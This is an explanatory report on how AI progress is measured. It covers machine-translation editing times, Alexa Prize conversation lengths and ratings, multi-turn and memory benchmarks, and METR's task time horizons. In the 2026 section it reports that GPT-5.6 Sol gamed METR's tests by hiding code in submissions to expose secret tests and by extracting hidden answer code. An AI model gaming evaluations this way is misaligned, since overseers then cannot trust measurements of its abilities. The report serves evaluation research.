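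Translated's *Lara 3 Overview* (2026) reports the latest evaluation, which is another approval test. Three translators compared the new Lara with Google Translate, DeepL, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on texts from WMT25, and Lara had the highest approval rate. Translated, which sells Lara, again ran the test itself, and approval rates can't extend a series of editing times measured in seconds.

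Translated's definition of the goal has also loosened. Its *The Future of AI Translation* describes the singularity as AI consistently matching top human quality at scale, and doesn't mention editing time. Marco Trombetti, the chief executive who presented the original forecast, has become more critical of current technology. The description of his talk *Translation and the limits of autoregressive transformers* (Trombetti, 2025) presents translation as a task that exposes the limits of today's AI designs. An outsider cannot tell from what the company has published whether the trend in editing time continued.

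### Editing times in independent studies

*DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022) describes a controlled experiment with 18 professional translators, three for each of six languages. They all translated the same 112 short English documents. For each document, one translator in each language started from scratch, another corrected a Google Translate draft, and the third corrected a draft from mBART-50, an open model. The translators rotated roles so that fast translators and easy documents would not all end up in one group.

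With the words per minute converted to seconds per word, the medians for Google Translate were:

| Language | From scratch | Correcting Google Translate | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 4.4 | 2.1 | 119% |
| Italian | 6.8 | 3.2 | 96% |
| Arabic | 4.6 | 2.8 | 84% |
| Ukrainian | 7.5 | 4.9 | 71% |
| Turkish | 3.4 | 2.4 | 34% |
| Vietnamese | 5.9 | 4.6 | 32% |

(The speed-up is a separate median, so it does not follow exactly from the other two columns.)

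Editing time depends on the translator's speed as well as the quality of the machine translation. Turkish translators edited Google Translate's output faster than Italian translators did, but they were already fast when translating from scratch, and the machine helped them much less. Translated's account of its data includes no times for translation from scratch, so part of a fall in editing time could come from faster translators.

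The experiment also supports timing people instead of asking them. Four of the 18 translators thought correcting a machine's translation was slower than translating from scratch, although all of them were faster when correcting. Sarti and colleagues did not assess the quality of the finished translations, so we can't tell from the study whether the translators saved some of that time by translating less accurately.

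The best evidence for ordinary commercial work is *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023), which analysed the records of TranslateMedia, a translation company, from January 2019 to June 2021. The records covered 90 million words, 879 linguists and 11 language pairs. Correcting machine translations was on average 66% faster than translating from scratch, but the result ranged from 130% faster for English–French to 7% slower for English–Swedish.

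A few extreme records can change the result. For English–Polish, correcting machine output was 18% faster with all records included and 4% slower without the outliers. One job was recorded at 9,721 words an hour, about as fast as anyone could read the source and the draft, yet the translator had also changed about a fifth of the text. The jobs weren't a random sample either, because managers and clients chose which texts to translate by machine, often repetitive ones.

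The middle half of Terribile's post-editing jobs took between 2.5 and 6.8 seconds per word. For the same years, the straight line through Translated's figures gives 2.2 to 2.6 seconds, at or beyond the fast end of that range. The difference, which may come from Translated's hand-picked translators and its 10-second limit, means that one company's seconds per word are a poor guide to another's.

Terribile's data also show that human translations often take longer to check than the 1-second target. At TranslateMedia, a second linguist revised every translation, and for texts that people had translated from scratch, the middle half of these revisions took between 0.9 and 3 seconds per word. Translated's detailed account defines the target as the time needed to check a colleague's translation that needs no editing, but its press release describes it as the time spent correcting a colleague's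 work, which usually needs some editing.

If 1.5 seconds is the fair human standard, the straight line reached it around 2024, the constant-percentage curve reaches it around 2026, and the levelling curve around 2027. The choice of human standard then affects the date as much as the shape of the curve does.

### How the average can mislead

Because Translated's method drops unedited sentences, its score can get worse when the machine improves. If five of ten equally long sentences take a translator 2 seconds per word to edit and the other five take 4, the average is 3. If the machine then improves and translates the five easier sentences perfectly, the translator only has to read them, at 1 second per word, and the average over all ten falls to 2.5. But Translated's method removes those five sentences, so the average it reports rises to 4.

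In DivEMT, translators accepted about 25% of Google Translate's Dutch and Italian sentences unchanged, but only 3% of the Ukrainian and Vietnamese ones, so a filter that drops unchanged sentences would remove much more text for some languages than for others. Phrase's *Where Machine Beats Memory in Translation Speed*, from another seller of translation software, keeps those sentences in. With them included, the average in its example falls from 4.8 seconds to 3.6, as it should when the drafts improve. Translated's series may therefore understate progress. The filter also makes the 1-second target odd, because a perfect translation would never be counted.

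Average editing time can also fall without any improvement in the machine, because translators spend no time correcting errors they miss. Translated itself warns of a ["fluency trap"], in which a smooth sentence hides a wrong meaning. By its count, a first professional review left about 10 of the original 50 errors per thousand words. Terribile found that linguists revised post-edited translations 38% faster than human ones, but she could not tell whether the post-edited texts were better or the revisers were less careful.

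Translated's average editing time leaves out unedited sentences, so a translator who accepts a sentence without reading it does not affect the average, but one who skims a sentence and fixes only a comma lowers it. Translated paid its freelancers by the word, both for words they translated and for words the machine had processed, which rewarded speed.

The company considers these effects negligible. The number of errors in its finished translations did not change significantly over the period, which is a good reason to doubt that translators became careless. The time they spent on perfect translations also stayed stable, so the software did not speed up their reading, though it could still have made corrections quicker to type. Neither check rules out a changing mix of texts, languages or translators. ModernMT's *The March Towards AI Singularity and Why It Matters* adds that translators used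 machine drafts only when they found them useful. If they became better at spotting useless drafts, that would also lower the average editing time.

Still, editing time is a better measure than the number of changes, because a translator can spend a minute working out that a single word is wrong. Terribile found no strong correlation between translators' speed and the share of characters they edited.

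### What "singularity" meant

"Singularity" usually refers to a point at which machines become smarter than people. The translation company Translated used it for the day when a top professional spends no longer editing a machine's translation than a colleague's. TNW called the definition questionable.

ModernMT argues that progress in translation is a proxy for progress towards artificial general intelligence, a machine that can learn any intellectual task a person can, because translation requires a deep understanding of context. The press release went further and claimed that many AI researchers consider the two problems equivalent.

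Even if that were true of perfect translation, an average of 1 second per word would not demonstrate it. The average comes from everyday jobs in six languages with plenty of training data. Trombetti told TNW that his forecast applied to the top ten languages and texts of average complexity, and that some rare languages and subjects might never reach that level. A system could mistranslate every sentence like the one about the two male nurses and still reach the target, because such sentences are rare and a translator needs only a few extra seconds to fix each one.

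ModernMT, the engine that almost all of the company's translators came to prefer, also does nothing but translate. Even if its drafts had needed only 1 second of editing per word in 2022, it could not have answered a question or fixed a program.

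## How long a chatbot conversation lasts, and how well it holds up

Researchers time how long people keep talking to a chatbot, ask how good the conversation was, or test whether the chatbot still gets things right after many exchanges. They use these measures because a conversation has no obvious finishing point and, unlike a translation, no source text to check it against. The measures can give different results, since a chatbot can keep someone talking for half an hour with made-up film trivia, while a good assistant may finish its job in one reply.

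### The Alexa Prize

The Alexa Prize, a contest in which university teams built chatbots for Amazon's voice assistant, provides a public record of conversation length. Amazon announced it in 2016 and named winners in 2017, 2018, 2020, 2021 and 2023. The goal was a 20-minute conversation with a rating of at least 4 out of 5.

According to Amazon Science, the company's research site, a team had to earn an overall score of 4.0 from a panel of judges, and the judges had to find that at least two-thirds of its conversations in the final round stayed coherent and engaging for 20 minutes. The first team to do both would have been eligible for a $1 million research grant for its university, but no team did.

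Two groups tested the chatbots. The larger was the American public, according to *Conversational AI* (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, 2018). Anyone with an Alexa device could say "Alexa, let's chat" and reach one of the competing chatbots without learning which. Amazon's software turned the speech into text and read the chatbot's replies aloud. People knew they were talking to a machine and could stop whenever they liked. When they stopped, Alexa asked them to rate how they felt about speaking with this chatbot again, from one to five stars.

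The finals took place behind closed doors. In 2018, one person talked to the chatbot while three others judged independently. The conversation ended when two of the three judges signalled that it should, and the judges then rated it (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018, *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems*). The judges therefore determined how long a conversation lasted in the finals, whereas users decided when to stop at home.

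Amazon described its judges in the first two finals as independent. One judge in 2021 was Amazon's head of Alexa developer strategy, according to Amazon Science's *Alexa Prize faculty advisors provide insights on the competition*.

| Year | Winner | Winner's rating in the finals | Winner's average duration in the finals | 90th-percentile duration, ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | University of Washington | 3.17 | 10:22 | – |
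| 2018 | University of California, Davis | 3.1 | 9:59 | – |
| 2020 | Emory University | 3.81 | – | 14:19 |
| 2021 | Czech Technical University | 3.28 | 14:14 | 12:07 |
| 2023 | University of California, Santa Barbara | – | – | 9:08 |

The results for the first two winners come from Amazon's *University of Washington Students Win Inaugural Alexa Prize* and *2018 Alexa Prize Winner Is the University of California, Davis*. Emory NLP's *Alexa Prize Winner 2020* (2020) gives the ratings of the top three teams but no durations. Amazon's announcement of the 2023 winner gives neither a rating nor a duration.

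Most of these chatbots were collections of smaller programs. One might follow a script about films, another might look up facts, and a third might generate text with a neural network. Each produced a possible reply, and a selection program chose one. The scripts worked well as long as the user stayed on the scripted subject. When Amazon ran the 2018 winner again in 2020, 37% of its interactions were about films, compared with 5% to 20% for the 2020 finalists.

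### Why the finals and the public gave different trends

The winners' durations in the finals seem to rise from about 10 minutes to 14, while the public's durations fall from over 14 minutes to about 9. Part of the difference arises because the finals figure is an average over one chatbot's judged conversations, while the public figure is a 90th percentile, the length that only one conversation in ten exceeds.

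Suppose ten conversations last 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12 and 20 minutes. The median is 2.5 minutes, the average is just over 5, and the 90th percentile is 12. If the eight shortest conversations became twice as long, the 90th percentile would still be 12. The 90th percentile describes the people who talked longest and leaves out those who gave up early. In practice, most people gave up early. Khatri and colleagues report a median of only 2 minutes 18 seconds for the public in 2018.

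Amazon chose the 90th percentile deliberately. In *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize*, Gabriel, Liu and colleagues call it a strong proxy for how long a chatbot can hold a committed person's interest. The finals test something similar, so the two series should have moved together.

Between 2020 and 2021, conversations in the finals of Amazon's SocialBot challenge got longer, while the 90th-percentile length of conversations with the public fell by 15%. VentureBeat's *Amazon taps its SocialBot challenge to boost conversational AI* reports that conversations in the 2021 finals averaged 12 minutes 42 seconds across all the chatbots, more than double the 2020 average, which must therefore have been under 6 minutes 21 seconds. Emory's winning chatbot may have lasted longer than its rivals, but conversations in the finals probably didn't lengthen steadily from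 year to year.

The public series also falls throughout only because it starts in 2020. Gabriel and colleagues give earlier figures for a slightly different measure, the 90th-percentile conversation length averaged across the finalist teams at the end of the semifinals. It rose from 9 minutes 58 seconds in 2018 to 12 minutes 19 seconds in 2020. Hu, Liu and colleagues report in *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Fourth Alexa Prize* that it fell to 11 minutes 17 seconds in 2021.

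Hu and colleagues blame much of the decline in 2021 on the teams' experiments. Emory replaced its winning approach with one that turned each remark into logical statements and drew conclusions from them. If a user said their dog was wagging its tail, the chatbot could infer that the dog was happy. The new approach worked well for remarks its hand-written rules covered and badly for the rest. The Czech team relied less on its proven scripts and more on generated text, but still won the finals.

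Users may also have become harder to please. During the 2021 contest, Amazon sent a small share of users to the 2020 winner, and they rated it 9.7% lower than users had a year before, though its outdated knowledge would also have hurt its rating. Rising expectations can't explain the whole decline, because the average grade trained annotators gave the finalists' individual replies also fell, from 2.88 to 2.46 out of 5.

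The starting point may also have been unusually high. Amazon measured it in late May 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when many Americans were at home and may have been more willing to chat with a smart speaker.

By 2023 the teams were using large language models, and the 90th-percentile length of the public's conversations was lower still. *Advancing Open Domain Dialog* (Johnston, Flagg and colleagues, 2023) reports that ratings fell too. The new models took longer to reply, which strongly affected users' ratings, and people knew about text chatbots by then and expected more. Both changes may have shortened conversations as well, but the paper links them only to ratings.

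Conversation length depended heavily on the device. The 90th percentile was 9 minutes 8 seconds overall but 14 minutes 27 seconds on devices with a screen, where the chatbots could show pictures and suggested answers. Amazon advertised the contest on those screens for part of the season and then cut back, so the mix of devices changed from week to week. The 2023 finals used only devices with screens.

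The 2023 paper also seems to contradict itself. It reports that by the finals the maximum duration had matched and then exceeded the previous contest's, but the 9:08 for 2023 is well below the 12:07 for 2021. The 9:08 may belong to the chatbot with the best rating instead of the one with the longest conversations, or the maximum may come from a single good day. The fall from 2021 to 2023 is therefore less certain than the table suggests.

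The contest therefore gives no usable growth rate for conversation length. Its most careful comparison over time suggests modest progress. In June 2020, Amazon compared that year's five finalists with the 2018 winner, after refreshing the older chatbot's data. The 2018 winner averaged 3.56 stars over a week, and the finalists scored between 3.56 and 3.73.

### Why longer is not always better

The chatbot that placed third in the 2021 Alexa socialbot competition kept the judges talking longer than the winner did, but it was rated lower. University at Buffalo's *UB team earns bronze in Alexa socialbot competition* (2021) reports that its conversations averaged 14 minutes 45 seconds with a rating of 3.16, against 14 minutes 14 seconds and 3.28 for the winner. Gabriel and colleagues found that chatbots with longer conversations tended to have higher ratings over several years of the contest.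 But the link is loose, and it depends on people talking for pleasure.

When people want something done, a short conversation can mean the chatbot succeeded. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula and gets the right one has no reason to continue. If the first three formulas fail, the session is four times as long and much worse. Minutes are also a poor unit for comparing systems of different speeds, since a five-second pause before every reply lengthens the conversation without adding any content.

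Counting turns, each a message and a reply, at least removes the effect of slow replies. Microsoft used this measure for XiaoIce, a companion chatbot it launched in China in 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 23 turns per session.

Microsoft designed XiaoIce to maximise the number of turns per conversation over the long run. Zhou and colleagues noted that adding practical skills can lower this number at first, because users get what they came for sooner, but they expected the added trust to bring people back.

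Sessions in public logs of general-purpose assistants are much shorter. LMSYS-Chat-1M (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 language models, averaging 2 turns each. WildChat (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains a million conversations with ChatGPT, averaging about 2.5 turns.

People used XiaoIce for company and ChatGPT mostly for answers, drafts and code, so the tenfold drop in conversation length doesn't mean that chatbots got worse. The logs also aren't typical of all chatbot use. Both sets came from free websites whose visitors knew that researchers might keep their messages, and many visitors to the LMSYS site had come to try out models. Because the two sets came from different websites, they can't establish a trend either.

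A rise in turns per session would be just as hard to interpret. It could mean that people trust assistants with more complicated work, that the assistants fail more often, or that developers have trained them to end every reply with a question.

### How good the conversation is

Ratings measure conversation quality directly, but they depend on who gives them. Hu and colleagues had outside evaluators rate 930 Alexa Prize conversations that users had already rated. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.207, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

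| Rating | Users | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 73 |
| 2 | 155 | 258 |
| 3 | 168 | 368 |
| 4 | 156 | 204 |
| 5 | 311 | 27 |

Users gave the lowest or highest rating almost half the time, while the evaluators did so about one time in nine. The users' average was 3.37 and the evaluators' was 2.84, so changing the raters alone can shift the average by half a star. The winning ratings of 2017, 2018 and 2021 all lie within 0.2 of one another. In a separate study, Hu and colleagues found that more agreeable people gave higher ratings.

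One remedy is to compare two chatbots using only ratings from people who rated both. In 2023 Amazon counted how many of these users preferred each chatbot, so generous and harsh raters counted equally. This method can rank two chatbots from the same season, but it can't compare chatbots from 2017 with those from 2023 unless someone keeps the old ones running.

Another approach is to judge individual replies. Google did this for Meena, a text chatbot that it described in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020). Crowd workers answered two questions about each reply: whether it made sense in context, and whether it was specific to that context. The score is the average of the two percentages:

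SSA = (% of replies that make sense + % of replies that are specific) ÷ 2

SSA stands for "sensibleness and specificity average". Suppose a user writes, "I just got back from Lisbon." The reply "That's nice" makes sense but would fit almost anything. "Did you try the custard tarts?" makes sense and is specific. "Yes, two of them are blue" is neither sensible nor specific. The score includes specificity because a chatbot could otherwise do well by giving vague replies.

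Meena scored 79%, people talking to each other scored 86%, and the best of the other chatbots in the comparison scored 56%. Meena was only seven points behind people in early 2020, but it was not nearly as reliable as a person. The raters didn't check whether replies were true, and the conversations lasted at most 28 turns. A chatbot could also contradict itself between turns and still score well, as long as each reply made sense on its own.

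In the Turing test, a person tries to tell a machine from a human by conversation alone. Ram and colleagues deliberately avoided it for the Alexa Prize because they wanted users to have a good conversation instead of trying to unmask the machine. Jones and Bergen ran a version with a five-minute limit in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each participant exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person.

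When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, participants picked it over the real person as the human in 73% of games. Without that character, they picked it in only 36%. They picked GPT-4o, also without a character, in 21% of games, about the same as the 23% for ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

The character description made the model better at seeming like a stranger on the internet, which is what the test measures, but not more capable. An assistant's usual helpful manner would otherwise reveal that it is a machine. The conversations were also short, with a median of eight messages. The result is good evidence that a 2025 model could pass for a person in a brief chat, but it doesn't show whether the model would have kept its story consistent for an hour.

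### What happens when a request arrives in pieces

People rarely put everything they want into one message, and they often add requirements after seeing a result. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues measured how much this worsens chatbots' answers. They took tasks with checkable answers, such as programming problems, database queries and school mathematics, and split each instruction into parts.

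For example, the instruction "Write a function that adds up a list of prices, ignores negative numbers, adds 20% tax and rounds to two decimals" might be split into four messages. The first would request a function that totals prices, and the next three would add the rules for negative numbers, tax and rounding. After each message, the model being tested can ask a question or attempt an answer. A second language model plays the user and reveals at most one part per turn.

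By the end of the conversation, the model has received the same information as in the single-message version, but scores were 39% lower on average across 15 models and six kinds of task. This is a relative drop, so a score of 90 would fall to about 55.

Cutting up the instruction could have lost some of its meaning, so Laban and colleagues also gave the models all the parts as a list in one message. Scores stayed at about 95% of those with the original instruction, so most of the drop came from spreading the parts over several turns.

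The researchers ran every task ten times to see whether the models had lost ability or consistency. A model's score in its better runs fell by only about 16%, but the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but much less consistently. Typically, a model guessed at the missing details, produced a full answer too early, and then patched that answer as new requirements arrived, even when starting again would have been easier.

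Repeating all the requirements in a final message helped. On the tasks where Laban and colleagues tried this, GPT-4o scored about 93 with the whole instruction at once, 59 with the parts spread over several turns, and 77 with the recap. A user who is no longer making progress with an assistant can do something similar by writing out all the requirements in a new conversation.

The simulated user may exaggerate the loss, because it moves on to the next requirement even when the function ignores the tax, while a real person would probably complain. On the other hand, it never changes its mind or contradicts itself, as real users do. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier and several generations have followed, so 39% is an estimate for that period, not for today's assistants.

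The number of turns also differs from the length of a task, which METR measures in human working time. A user can spread a two-minute task over six messages or assign a day's work in one. The drop in scores depends on how the user supplies information, so it can affect tasks that a skilled person would finish in minutes.

### Remembering earlier conversations

An assistant used for months also has to recall what its user said weeks ago. LoCoMo, which Maharana, Lee and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2024), tests this on conversations of hundreds of turns over up to 35 sessions. Language models with invented personalities and life events generated the conversations, and people corrected the inconsistencies. The questions cover single facts, facts scattered over several sessions, and the order of events.

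People scored about 88 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers, while the best model that read the conversation directly scored under 40. Some of the models could not read a whole conversation at once, so low scores partly reflected that limit.

That limit has since eased, and LoCoMo's conversations now fit easily into a model's input, which makes them a weak test of long-term memory. In *Mem0* (2025), Chhikara, Khant and colleagues used LoCoMo to test a memory system that extracts facts from a conversation and looks them up later. The system answered about 67% of the questions correctly. A model that reread the entire conversation for every question answered about 73% correctly, though it was slower and more expensive.

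LongMemEval (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) places the evidence for its 500 questions in much longer chat histories. Some questions have answers that change over time. If a user mentions living in Leeds in one session and moving to Bristol in a later one, the assistant should answer "Bristol" when asked where the user lives. Others are about information the user never gave, and the correct response is to say so.

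When GPT-4o received only the sessions that contained the answer, it got about 87% of the questions right. With a history of roughly 115,000 tokens (words and parts of words), it got about 61%. The model could usually answer from the relevant sessions alone, so most of the drop must have come from difficulty finding them among everything else.

Wu and colleagues also tried a smaller set of questions on ChatGPT, entering the history session by session as a user would. ChatGPT answered about 58% correctly, compared with 92% for the same underlying model when it could read the whole history at once. ChatGPT's memory feature kept short notes on each session instead of the full text, and newer notes sometimes replaced details needed to answer a later question.

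## The length of task an AI can complete

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. This gives a better idea of how much work a model can do than the length of a chat, since a long conversation isn't necessarily a difficult one. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates that the model succeeds half the time. The estimate rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

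These minutes and hours are always human working time. A problem that a programmer could solve in ten minutes is a ten-minute task, even if an agent works on it all night. Agents usually take less time than people, according to METR, partly because they can often write a program in one go.

### How METR calculates it

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST contributes 97 tasks, mostly software work that takes people between a minute and 30 hours. Seven are machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours. The other 66 are single steps that take a person at most 30 seconds, which METR needed because early models couldn't complete anything longer.

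| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Work out from examples how to convert one data format into another, and write the program |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics processor |

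Each task has to be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could finish them in an hour by doing one each. Debugging a complicated system is closer to what METR has in mind, since each repair can reveal a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones would understand.

METR then hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they could. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes 120, the geometric mean is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes, while the ordinary average would be 75. Kwa and colleagues collected over 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. They had no usable timing for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

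The models attempt the same tasks, about eight times each, and a program scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. Some tasks have a sliding score, such as how fast the finished code runs, and the model passes these if it reaches a threshold based on human results. On RE-Bench, the threshold is the average score people achieved after seven to nine hours.

The next step is to fit a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the human time for the task:

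p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR writes the same formula with logarithms, as p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). When t equals h, t/h is 1, so p is 50% whatever the value of β. A computer searches for the h and β that make the recorded passes and failures most likely.

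If a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and β is 1, the formula predicts success on 80% of attempts at 15-minute tasks, 50% at one-hour tasks and 20% at four-hour tasks. If β is 2 and the horizon is still 60 minutes, the predictions are 94%, 50% and 6%. The horizon is calculated from the model's results on tasks of every length, not only those that take about an hour.

A model with a predicted success rate of 50% can still succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

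Many of the tasks are variations on one another, so METR groups them into families and gives each task a weight of 1 divided by the square root of the family's size. A family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

To get the 95% confidence interval, Kwa and colleagues drew 10,000 new samples of task families, tasks and attempts from the existing data and recalculated the horizon for each one. The interval leaves out the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results.

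Finally, METR plots each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. The slope gives the doubling time.

### From two seconds to five hours

These are METR's estimates from January 2026, except for GPT-2, whose value comes from Kwa and colleagues because METR did not retest models from before 2023:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
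|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |

From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon grew by a factor of 60 ÷ 3.5 = 17.1, which is 4.1 doublings. The releases were 713 days apart, so the horizon doubled about every 174 days. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, it grew by a factor of 5.3, which is 2.4 doublings in 273 days, or one every 113 days.

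Growth seems to have sped up, but each doubling time is estimated from only two points. If the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 170 minutes, the bottom of its interval, the second doubling time is 182 days and growth did not speed up. At 729 minutes, the top of the interval, the doubling time is 76 days.

Progress was also uneven over the period behind the 174-day figure. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new tasks, hardly better than GPT-4 fourteen months earlier. The horizon then rose to 60 minutes in just over nine months, doubling about every 80 days. A trend that begins in 2024 looks steep because it starts right after a slow period.

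METR's own fits use all the frontier models in a period. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with an interval of 166 to 240. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it compared the old and new versions:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
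| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 197-day figure still uses the old values for the three earliest models. If the horizon doubles every 207 days, it grows about 3.4-fold in a year; if it doubles every 89 days, it grows about 17-fold. The recent figure is based on few models. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from 2024 and early 2025 and put little confidence in a trend fitted to those alone.

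Much of the faster improvement in the last column comes from the choice of tasks. On the revised set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower early estimates and higher later ones make the trend line steeper, though the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

### Corrections and new models in 2026

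In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The calculation had included a penalty on steep curves (regularisation), which made every curve slightly too shallow. Strong models succeed at most of the tasks, so a curve that falls too slowly reaches 50% success at too long a task length. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the January values for the newest models are probably somewhat high.

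Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a corrected horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that its interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and it failed too few to give much evidence of where its limit lies. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of those months could be real or a statistical artefact.

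In May METR added a new record, a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR's tasks do not reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol raised a different problem in June. METR (2026) detected more cheating by it than by any other public model it had tested in the same type of harness. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

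| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

None of these rules works well. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it never did. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which raises the top of the interval to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

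METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had the right to approve the text before publication, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

By September METR was also using other kinds of test. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) chose five tasks to help judge whether the model would greatly speed up Anthropic's own research. One was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

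METR's newest release, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), also states in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

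Newsroom America also writes that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the original figure was about seven months. Four is closer to the rate since 2023. Over two years, the horizon grows about elevenfold if it doubles every seven months and 64-fold if it doubles every four.

### Tidy tasks, nearly all of them software

METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, unlike most work. Lee points out that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks and require dealing with other people. The goal can change, and colleagues may disagree about whether the work is any good.

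Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task was novel, whether resources were limited and whether the environment changed while the agent worked. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But performance improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks, with no sign that progress on the messier ones was levelling off.

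This suggests that tidy tasks inflate the horizon more than its growth. But the test only covers models up to 2025, and even its messiest tasks had an automatic score, so it can't show whether the same is true of work that nobody knows how to grade. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by an algorithm.

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that growth is slower on real work too, using data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the length of real research task OpenAI's models could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. This comparison covers only four months at one company, but it is a more direct test of everyday work than the messiness scores, and it suggests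 the opposite.

In a note for METR, a researcher who co-wrote the time-horizon paper gives a reason to expect such a gap. Any task that a computer can grade can also be used for training, and developers now train models on enormous numbers of these tasks. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies do, which is hard for a small non-profit.

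The same author mentions a result that doesn't fit the method. OpenAI tested models on freelance programming jobs and found no correlation between a job's pay and how often a model succeeded at it. Pay should roughly follow the hours a job takes, so success should fall as pay rises. The author doesn't know why success didn't fall.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the chart covers only software development and therefore isn't evidence of general intelligence. METR agrees about the scope, and has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with horizons that can be far longer or shorter than those for software. Marcus also calls a 50% success rate a low bar. At 80%, the horizons that Kwa and colleagues measured were four to six times shorter.

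### Whose working time?

The people METR timed had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they had never seen the code before, while a company's own programmer might have worked on it for years.

Kwa and colleagues measured how much familiarity with the code affects completion time, using a small set of repairs to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict.

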